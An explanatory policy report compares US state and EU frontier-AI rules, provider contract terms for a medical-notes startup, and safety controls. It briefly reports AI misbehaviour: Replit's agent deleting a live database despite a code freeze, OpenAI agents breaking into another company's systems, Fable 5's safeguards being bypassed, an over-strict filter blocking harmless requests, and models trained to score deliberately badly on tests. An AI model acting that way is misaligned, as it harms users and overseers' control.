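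The comparison below draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that covers events up to June 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Approved in 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
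| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |

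A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and how it protects its model. The main difference between the California, New York and Illinois laws is that only Illinois requires an audit. California's legislature added a compulsory audit to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The first version of New York's law also had one, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition.

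SB 53 also imposes duties on frontier developers below the $500 million line. It defines a frontier developer by compute alone, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who reveal a serious danger.

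Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The basic duties also apply to frontier developers below the revenue line, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only those above it. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. The law's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so the state has much less power to make smaller ones comply.

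New York's first version was stricter about cheap models, covering those that cost at least $5 million to distil from a larger one, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The final version uses California's criterion, so smaller frontier developers can expect broadly similar basic duties in both states, but less time to report an incident in New York.

California's definition of a frontier developer counts the compute from the original training run together with later modifications. On a strict reading, a startup that fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer, even if it adds only a little training. The EU's one-third rule would easily exclude the same startup.

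These laws apply to very few companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heaviest duties apply but California's and New York's do not. Public estimates miss models whose developers disclose nothing, so the true number above 10^26 is probably higher.

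### Where the federal bills stand

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, but Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three proposals from 2026 would change the legal position of large model providers.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more than any of the three states requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours,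 according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In July, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

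The November 2026 elections have made all three harder to predict. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys Uuk cites. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

The federal government's arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give the government access to a model before release, and five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models. An earlier order, from December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Until a court or Congress removes those laws, a frontier developer has to comply with them. The notes company has less at stake because the state frontier laws never applied to it, though a broad federal override could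 also remove the state consumer laws that do apply to it.

### Four firms classified

The table applies these rules to four invented firms. It assumes that each sells in the EU, California and New York.

| Firm | EU duties for the model | EU duties for the product | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a model | None | Yes, heavy only if the use is high-risk | None |
| Fine-tunes a 10^25 FLOP model with 10^21 FLOP | None | Same | None |
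| Trains a model with 3×10^23 FLOP | Basic duties of a model provider | Same, if it also sells a product | None |
| Trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP on $50 million of revenue | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | Same, if it also sells a product | Basic duties only |

The notes company rents its model, so the provider has the duties for the model and the company is responsible for its own software. The company should decide whether that software is a medical device and keep a written record of its reasons, because nearly all its other duties under the Act depend on the answer.

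The firm that fine-tunes spent about $2,500 on computing. It used a ten-thousandth of the original model's compute, far below the limit of one third. Even if it didn't know the original figure and had to use the lower fallback limit, that limit would be about 33 times the compute it used. Its legal position is almost the same as the notes company's, although, unlike the notes company, it could have weakened the model's safeguards.

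Training a model with 3×10^23 FLOP costs about $750,000, which a well-funded startup can afford. That is enough compute, for example, to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 6 trillion tokens. If the model can write about many subjects, the firm becomes a model provider in the EU and needs the documentation, copyright policy and training summary. This applies even if the firm uses the model only inside its own product, because selling the product also puts the model on the market. The smaller model that the notes company could perhaps afford would take less than 10^23 FLOP to train and would probably stay outside these rules.

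The firm with $50 million in revenue has trained a model that costs about $500 million at midpoint prices, so investors must have paid for it. In the EU, it has the same systemic-risk duties as OpenAI. Its maximum fine is €15 million, roughly a third of its annual revenue, because the Act sets the limit at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. California would receive its basic reports but could not require it to write a safety framework. In Illinois, the firm should check whether the compulsory audit applies at its revenue.

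### Whether compute is a good test

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A chess program may use as much compute as a broadly capable language model, and two language models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in ability. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A company that kept every model below that threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue.

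Fixed compute thresholds also become less accurate measures of capability over time. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take well below the EU's upper threshold in two years. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem by letting more firms train harmless models above a fixed threshold.

The best argument for using compute as the threshold is that a firm can calculate it before training, without a regulator's help, from the number of parameters and training tokens. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists, and by then someone may already have stolen it or used it internally. Compute also works reasonably well as a first filter, if crossing the threshold leads to an assessment rather than directly to a penalty. The EU has part of such a system, because a provider can contest the classification, though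 it has to meet the duties while it waits.

Regulators could also update the thresholds. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and most American bills allow some revision. But this cannot solve the whole problem, because raising a threshold would miss efficient models with dangerous abilities, while lowering it would cover more models that have none.

### Whether revenue should spare a developer

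When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the models it covered, or more so. The bill, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and added a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties, which widens the gap for a firm like the one with $50 million in revenue.

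Such a firm is unusual but plausible. MiniMax had roughly similar revenue in 2025 and spent several times that amount. Investors may support a laboratory for years before it sells anything, and someone can use a model to help attack a computer network even if the model's developer has no customers.

Legislators considered, but later dropped, a provision for SB 53 under which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would still have required a new act. The EU's power to designate a model directly is much faster, but it gives officials more discretion and depends on their noticing the model.

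A revenue threshold is better suited to deciding how much help a firm gets, or how detailed its reports must be, than to deciding whether it must test a dangerous model. Supporters of a threshold can point out that safety frameworks and audits take staff, and that a young company may have few to spare. Revenue is a fair measure of that constraint, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A firm that has raised $500 million for a training run can pay for tests even if it had little revenue last year.

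Low compute thresholds can also burden small firms. The EU's lower threshold covers a model that costs $250,000 to train, even though such a model may only draft emails. Documentation and a copyright policy are modest burdens for a large provider but could take weeks of a small team's time. However, firms that build on the model need the documentation for their own safety work, whether or not the model could cause a catastrophe. A low threshold is therefore easier to defend for this kind of duty than for outside audits or cybersecurity reviews.

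### Regulating the company or the capability

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that duties should depend on the company, for instance on its spending on AI research and development, rather than on any one model. Such a rule would still cover a company that had learned to train excellent models cheaply. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as securing its computers against theft, protecting employees who report dangers, and supervising models it uses but never releases. The rule's weakness is that a small newcomer might build a dangerous model before its spending attracts attention.

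Michigan's HB 4668, still at an early stage in mid-2026, combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer whose computing spending exceeded $5 million for a single model and $100 million across its models over the previous twelve months. CSIS thinks the sponsors may have had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. That model reportedly cost only $6 million, but the experiments behind it seem to have cost far more. The bill would exclude the firm that spent $750,000 on a single model and cover the one that spent $500 million, regardless of revenue.

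A capability test would measure the danger directly, for example by checking whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without help. The EU's definition of systemic risk already refers to capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. But the Commission decided that it could not list every ability that makes a model general-purpose, and it has left open whether to use benchmarks later. Anyone writing a capability rule would have to choose the tests, update them as models improve, and stop developers from training models to score well or deliberately badly on them. A small firm might also have to pay for expensive tests to learn that the law did not apply to it.

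The most practical arrangement would use each measure for what it does well. Compute or spending could identify the firms that must test their models, the test results could determine which safeguards a model needs, and revenue could affect how much paperwork a firm does and how much help it gets. Regulators would still need the power to designate models in case a small firm's model turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

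### The charge that large firms want rules that hinder rivals

Some critics suspect that large AI companies support regulation because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply with it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends rules to its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. OpenAI had given critics some grounds for suspicion in 2023, when it called for the licensing of powerful models, because a licence requirement can keep newcomers out of a market.

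Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported SB 53, which exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that harming startups would make no commercial sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer for the notes company. It is less complete for a startup that trains its own model and might take customers from Anthropic, but SB 53 requires little of that startup either.

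The history of the state laws suggests that large companies have been more successful at keeping their own duties light than at imposing heavy ones on rivals. CSIS found that the strictest proposals failed and that the ones that passed resemble what large developers were already doing. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes this requirement. Compulsory audits disappeared from two of the three state laws amid opposition from the industry.

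A law that copies current practice can still be useful because it stops a provider from cutting back later. A floor set at the provider's existing level had this effect in Laufer and colleagues' game. But the state laws cover only work to prevent catastrophes. A large provider could stop testing its model on medical questions without breaking these laws, and the notes company would have to rely on its contract to find out.

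## Writing the contract between a startup and its model provider

The notes company accepts its provider's standard terms the first time it uses the API, probably without speaking to anyone there. Those terms determine much of what the company can learn about the model, and what it can claim if the model fails. Before accepting them, a founder should list what the company's control measures require from the provider and look for each item in the terms.

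### What each side needs from the other

The notes company cannot test its summaries properly unless it knows which version of the model it is using and what weaknesses the provider has already found. It also needs enough notice to repeat its clinical tests before the provider replaces that version. If a summary omits an allergy and the company's own software is not the cause, someone at the provider has to investigate. The company must also know how long the provider keeps patients' notes, because hospitals will ask.

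The provider needs to know what the product does and who uses it, because questions about lethal doses are normal from a hospital but worrying from an anonymous account. The provider also relies on the startup to leave safety features switched on, report serious faults and cut off users who abuse the model.

### What the standard terms contain

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement from May 2025. The last column covers the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence that Alibaba chose for Qwen3-235B, the model Yuksel's hospital ran. OpenAI revised its agreement in December 2025, so details may differ, but the limit on liability is still twelve months' payments, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

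| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Customer decides whether they suit its use and where a person must review them | Customer is solely responsible for judging accuracy and suitability | User's responsibility |
| Promise of quality | None | Service will match its documentation in all material respects | None |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for new terms or prices; no promise about model changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Not needed, because the user keeps its own copy |
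| Reporting problems | Customer reports a compromised or attacked account | Customer reports unauthorised access | None |
| Grounds for suspension | Legal ban, broken rules, a threat to the service, loss of a supplier, or a material rise in costs | Legal requirement, broken rules, or a security emergency | Developer cannot suspend use |
| Most the provider pays | Twelve months' fees, excluding indirect losses | The same, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

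A founder should read the clause on permitted uses first, because it may prohibit the product. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid any use "in clinical practice", which on a plain reading excludes the notes company even if its software is not a medical device. The ban does not cover direct use of Google's cloud platform, which has separate terms that the company would have to check instead.

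OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are less strict. They describe the services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" and leave the customer to comply with health law. OpenAI publicises Abridge's use of its models, so it evidently does not treat this wording as a ban on drafting medical notes. But after an injury, OpenAI could argue that the hospital had used the model for something OpenAI never offered. A startup with American customers must also sign OpenAI's healthcare addendum before it sends any protected health information.

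Providers generally expect customers to leave safeguards in place. OpenAI prohibits customers from bypassing its safety measures, and won't cover a copyright claim over an output if the customer had disabled the relevant safety features. Google lets customers choose safety settings but may review applications that use weaker ones. If a filter blocks overdose records that doctors need, a medical notes company should get written permission to loosen the filter rather than work around it.

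It is reasonable for the customer to check the outputs, but checking them requires information, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these terms to supply its test results. OpenAI will send customers its independent audit reports once a year on request, but these cover security and don't measure how often a model leaves out a diagnosis.

The clauses on model changes protect the startup even less. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer notified of reduced functionality had five business days to decide whether to leave. A twelve-person company could hardly finish its clinical tests in that time. A new model might also perform better in general but miss more allergies, and OpenAI could reasonably deny that this reduced the service's functionality. The notes company should therefore ask for the right to stay on a fixed model version and for a notice period longer than its tests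 take.

Neither provider promises in its main terms to warn customers about a newly discovered fault in a model, and neither requires customers to report harmful outputs. The reporting clauses cover stolen passwords and attacks. If twenty medical startups each noticed the same model leaving out the same kind of test result, none would have a contractual duty to tell the provider. If one did, the provider would have no contractual duty to tell the others.

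Monitoring for misuse can conflict with patients' privacy. Anthropic is not allowed to train models on what its commercial customers submit. OpenAI promises not to either unless the customer agrees. Google makes the same promise for its paid service, but logs requests for a limited time to detect violations of its rules. Outside Europe, human reviewers may read what developers submit to Google's unpaid service, so an engineer who tested a free account with real clinical notes could expose those notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data to investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards. A hospital that insisted on deletion after one day could not have used that model.

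The clauses on losses expose the notes company to its greatest financial risk. Suppose the company pays its provider $60,000 a year, and a hospital recovers $2 million from the company after a faulty model contributes to an injury. Under either provider's cap, the company could normally recover at most $60,000 from its provider, which might argue that the $2 million was an indirect loss and that it owed nothing.

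The startup's promises to cover the provider's losses have no such cap. In May 2025, OpenAI's customers agreed to pay for third-party claims against OpenAI that related to their applications, with no stated exception for faults in the model. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to the data they submit. Every summary is based on submitted notes, so Anthropic could argue that this includes a claim over a bad summary, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach or unlawful conduct. In return, both providers cover certain intellectual property claims, which are a minor risk for a company that summarises hospitals' own records. These terms don't necessarily bind an injured patient, who has signed neither contract.

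Providers have a fair argument for capping their liability. A provider that earns $60,000 from a startup cannot accept unlimited losses from a product it has never seen, while the startup can allow for the risk in its prices. But the same cap applies to faults that only the provider could have prevented, and a sum that small gives a large provider little reason to prevent them. A narrower exception would be easier to defend, with a higher cap if the provider breaks a specific promise, such as giving the agreed notice of a model change.

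### What EU law requires providers to disclose

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to give documentation to firms that build on their models and to keep it up to date. This documentation includes some of the information that the contracts omit. It must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers may still protect trade secrets.

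An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the software and tools needed to build on the model;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

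The list omits test results, error rates and advance notice of a new version. The notes company could argue that understanding a model's limits requires test results, but a provider could answer with a general description of the model's weaknesses. Providers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to answer reasonable requests for additional information, normally within 14 days. A startup can also complain to the AI Office if it believes a provider has broken the Act. This may be more realistic for a small company than arbitration, which Anthropic and OpenAI require for contract disputes.

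If the product is high-risk, the Act will also require its maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The notes company could rely on this rule if its software counted as a high-risk medical device, but the obligations for such devices do not start until August 2028.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure duties do not adequately address divided responsibility when AI systems act on their own. The notes company would learn little from a document about the model regarding what might happen if the software began to book appointments or order tests.

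### How much providers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The researchers invited companies to submit reports on their practices, and gathered public information for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies could respond and disclose more during the process.

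The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and added new companies. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36.

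Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. They published more about tests of the models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A high score on a medical exam may therefore partly reflect questions the model has already seen, and the notes company cannot tell whether it does.

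Switching to an open-weight model would not necessarily solve this problem. IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish weights, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed considerably more than the others, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions, although the index included only four such companies. The index counts only public information, so a startup might get more information under a confidentiality agreement.

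### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order on foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led it to withdraw both models from everyone. Its other models kept running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's standard terms gave customers no compensation. They allow the company to suspend a service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it, require only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and exclude liability for the consequences.

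The customers had done nothing to cause the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after nearly three weeks without it. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

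Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a stricter filter that blocked harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to notify users when this happened. A startup that had tested only Fable 5 would have received some answers from an untested model.

Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order, so few startups can have depended on it. A startup using an older Claude model would have kept its service. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a withdrawal does, but it shows how quickly one can happen and how little the contract helps a startup afterwards. It is also a good reason not to move a medical product to a new model in its first week.

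A second provider is only a partial safeguard against such an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An older model from another provider, or an open-weight model on the startup's own machines, would be a safer backup.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies may need their own export controls if they build a restricted model into their software, because foreign employees or customers could use the model indirectly. The notes company probably doesn't know which doctors at a hospital hold foreign passports, so it should ask its provider who would have to check users' nationality.

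### What a small buyer can negotiate

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow separately agreed terms, so negotiation is legally possible. But getting a provider to negotiate is hard, because a lawyer's time on a $60,000 account could easily cost more than the account earns.

The notes company should therefore ask for things the provider can easily grant. It could plausibly request an email before a model change, a named contact for serious faults and written confirmation that it may draft clinical summaries, but not a much higher liability cap. The company should also avoid a large minimum spending commitment. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer immediately owed any unpaid part of its commitment if the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it because of OpenAI's breach.

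Large buyers can get better terms. In an older agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI agreed that material changes to its policies would apply only with the customer's consent, although using a new service counted as consent. Startups could seek similar terms by buying jointly, perhaps through a trade association or a group of hospitals that use their products. They would need advice on competition law, since they may be rivals, and would have to agree on which terms to seek. Notice of model changes is a good candidate because nearly every startup that rents a model needs it.

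Template contract clauses would save a small company the cost of drafting its own. The EU AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for contracts between makers of high-risk products and their suppliers. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has also published clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A provider can refuse voluntary clauses, but if a public hospital insists on them, the notes company can show its provider what the provider must supply for the sale to go ahead.

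The company's strongest argument is that it can leave. Customers can terminate their contracts with Anthropic at any time, while Anthropic must normally give them 30 days' notice. The main burden of leaving is repeating the clinical tests, so a company that has already tested a second model can credibly threaten to go. A large provider won't worry about losing one $60,000 customer, but it might if many customers could leave as easily.

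Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict customers from using their services to develop competing models. This makes it harder for startups to build their own models, and it will affect more of them as training gets cheaper. If the notes company trained its own summariser on thousands of summaries from OpenAI's model, OpenAI might object that the summariser competed with ChatGPT for Healthcare. The company should get permission first, or train on notes that doctors wrote themselves.

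### A division of duties for the notes company

The table lists what the notes company could propose to its provider. The time periods are suggestions, and the last column compares each duty with the usual terms.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Notes company's duty | Do usual terms cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Confirm in writing that the company may draft clinical summaries | Ask again before adding features that suggest a diagnosis or treatment | **Partly.** General medical clauses leave doubt |
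| Safeguards | Maintain the safety training and filters it has described | Leave them on, add clinical filters and require a doctor's approval | **Partly.** They bind the customer more than the provider |
| Tests and known limits | Supply results and known weaknesses for each version | Test summaries on realistic notes and keep the results | **Gap** on the provider's side; EU law fills part of it |
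| Model changes | Give 60 days' notice and keep the old version running meanwhile | Repeat its tests before switching | **Gap** |
| Serious faults | Warn affected customers within 24 hours of confirming a fault | Report suspected model faults within 24 hours, without patients' details | **Gap** in both directions |
| Patients' data | Never train on it, and disclose how long it keeps records and who can read them | Send only what the summary needs, with the hospital's authority | **Mostly** |
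| Suspension | Give notice where the law allows and offer an older version if possible | Keep a tested fallback and tell hospitals at once | **Partly.** Notice is uncertain |
| Losses | Pay for breaches of these duties, up to an agreed sum above a year's fees | Pay for faults in its own software and for tests it skipped | **Gap.** The low cap also covers the provider's own faults |

If the company can win only two changes, it should ask for notice of model changes and warnings about serious faults. Both help it prevent harm, while a higher liability cap would only increase what it could recover afterwards. If it moved to a model under the Apache licence, nobody would owe it the provider's duties, and it would need to find a hosting service or consultant willing to take on some of them.

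The company also has to compare this table with its hospital contracts. If it promises a hospital uninterrupted service but its provider can suspend the model overnight, the company is responsible for the outage. It should either promise the hospital less, for example by agreeing that doctors will read the original notes during an outage, or pay for a fallback that can keep the service running.

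## Running the controls and checking that they work

Once the contracts are in place, the notes company has to do the work it promised, even though it has no safety team. It can start by giving three people specific jobs. One engineer gets the authority to switch the product off without asking anyone, a colleague covers for that engineer at night and on holidays, and a doctor on a part-time contract reads summaries and decides which errors are serious.

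### Before launch, every day and after a failure

The table lists a minimum programme for the company and the work its provider must do at the same time. A startup that trains its own model must do the work in both columns.

| When | Notes company | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Decide which errors would block the release, test 300 summaries, try to make the software exceed its permissions, and practise switching it off and restoring records | Test the exact version the company will use, disclose its known weaknesses and name a contact for urgent faults |
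| Every day | Check every summary automatically for missing drugs and allergies, have the doctor read 20 at random, and review hospital doctors' corrections | Watch for misuse and faults across all customers, and answer urgent reports |
| After a failure | Stop the affected feature, save the logs, tell the hospitals, look for the same error in other summaries, and test the repair before restarting | Try to reproduce the fault, warn other affected customers, and repair or withdraw the model |

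How much the company can learn from the launch test depends on the number of summaries in it. If serious omissions occur at a rate q, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ n. If a test of 300 summaries finds no serious omissions, the company can rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. At 2,000 summaries a day, that still allows up to about 20 serious omissions daily, so hospital doctors have to keep checking the summaries. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 3,000 summaries. If each summary takes five minutes to review and review costs $100 an hour, the smaller test costs $2,500 and the larger one $25,000.

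Randomly chosen notes contain few unusual cases, so the doctor should also test a separate set of difficult files, such as long records with contradictory drug lists.

Permissions need a different kind of test, because telling a model not to do something does not prevent the software from doing it. The engineer should log in with a test account and try to make the software change a record or open another patient's file. If either attempt works, the engineer has to remove the permission rather than improve the instructions.

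Daily sampling is slow to reveal rare faults. If one summary in 1,000 omits an allergy, a doctor who reads 20 a day will find the first one after about 50 working days on average. Automatic checks cover every summary, but detect only errors that someone anticipated. The company should also run the same 50 saved notes through the product every week, because a change in the results may be the first sign that the provider has altered the model.

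Agreeing in advance when to stop the product is much easier than deciding during an emergency. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted after a serious failure in July 2026. When a monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The notes company could copy this rule for almost nothing. If a false alarm paused the product, its doctors would have to read the original notes, which is inconvenient but safe.

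### What the programme costs

Most published estimates cover the cost of complying with the law, not the cost of keeping a product safe. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, made the estimates that the European Commission used for its first draft of the AI Act. They estimated that a firm without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting a product) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

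*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) used the upper figures to estimate that a small firm could pay up to €400,000, which would cut the profits of a firm with €10 million in turnover by 40%. It was written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually argues for lighter regulation. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that this estimate assumed a firm had no quality system, when many already have one. Both estimates are forecasts based on a draft of the Act, and the simpler rules for small firms should now reduce the cost somewhat.

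The next table prices the notes company's own programme, using invented but plausible figures.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Half of one engineer's time | $90,000 |
| Doctor who reads 20 summaries each working day | $42,000 |
| Launch test and four retests after model changes | $12,500 |
| Outside security test | $30,000 |
| Monitoring software and log storage | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$194,500** |

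If the company also had to build a quality system from scratch, that would add roughly $300,000, based on the middle of the Commission study's range, for a first-year total of about $500,000. That is 17% of revenue for a company that earns $3 million, but 0.0025% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company would need a bigger programme, but even one that cost a hundred times as much would take only 0.25% of its revenue.

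Much of the cost is fixed because a test's precision depends on how many summaries the doctor reads, and hardly at all on how many the company sells. A firm with a hundred times as many customers still needs only 300 clean results to rule out the same error rate.

Some of the most useful controls are nearly free, including narrow permissions, a tested backup and a rule about when to stop. A small firm should put these in place first. If it can't afford an expensive control, it should reduce what the product does instead of running the full product without it. For example, if nobody can answer alerts at weekends, the notes company could switch off automatic summaries from Friday evening to Monday morning.

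### What firms publish about their controls

Two recent surveys compare AI companies' safety practices, though neither includes a firm as small as the notes company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. To qualify, an agent had to be general-purpose and available to the public. It also needed either large public interest or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion, belonged to certain industry groups, or had signed certain safety commitments. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents up to the end of 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct this information, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

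Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, giving 240 entries across 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could act on their own had no documented way. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on just one.

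Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Agents sold to businesses had the most missing information, at 66% of safety entries, even though that group includes products from large companies such as IBM and Salesforce. Companies that train frontier models have been under pressure for years to publish safety tests, which may explain the difference better than size does. Many of the business products let customers set up their own safeguards, so part of the work passes to them, and they may be small companies.

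The other survey is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine model developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades.

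eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest on the index, with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Z.ai, a much smaller company than xAI, ranked above it, so money alone does not ensure a good grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

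Both surveys measure what companies publish or report about their practices, not how safely their products work. They can therefore underrate a small firm that tests carefully but publishes nothing, and overrate a large one that publishes a detailed policy but doesn't follow it. OpenAI had the best grade for risk assessment in an index published in July 2026, the month its agents broke into another company's systems. The index's reviewers had, however, identified a relevant weakness and advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, rather than afterwards.

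### Three failures and where a control could have stopped them

#### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from a customer's written descriptions. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

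The agent could delete live data because it had direct access to the live database while Lemkin was still developing the application. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions shared one database. Replit could have prevented the loss by giving each version its own database. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and then announced that change. According to Replit's documentation, a published application now uses a different database from the editing tool.

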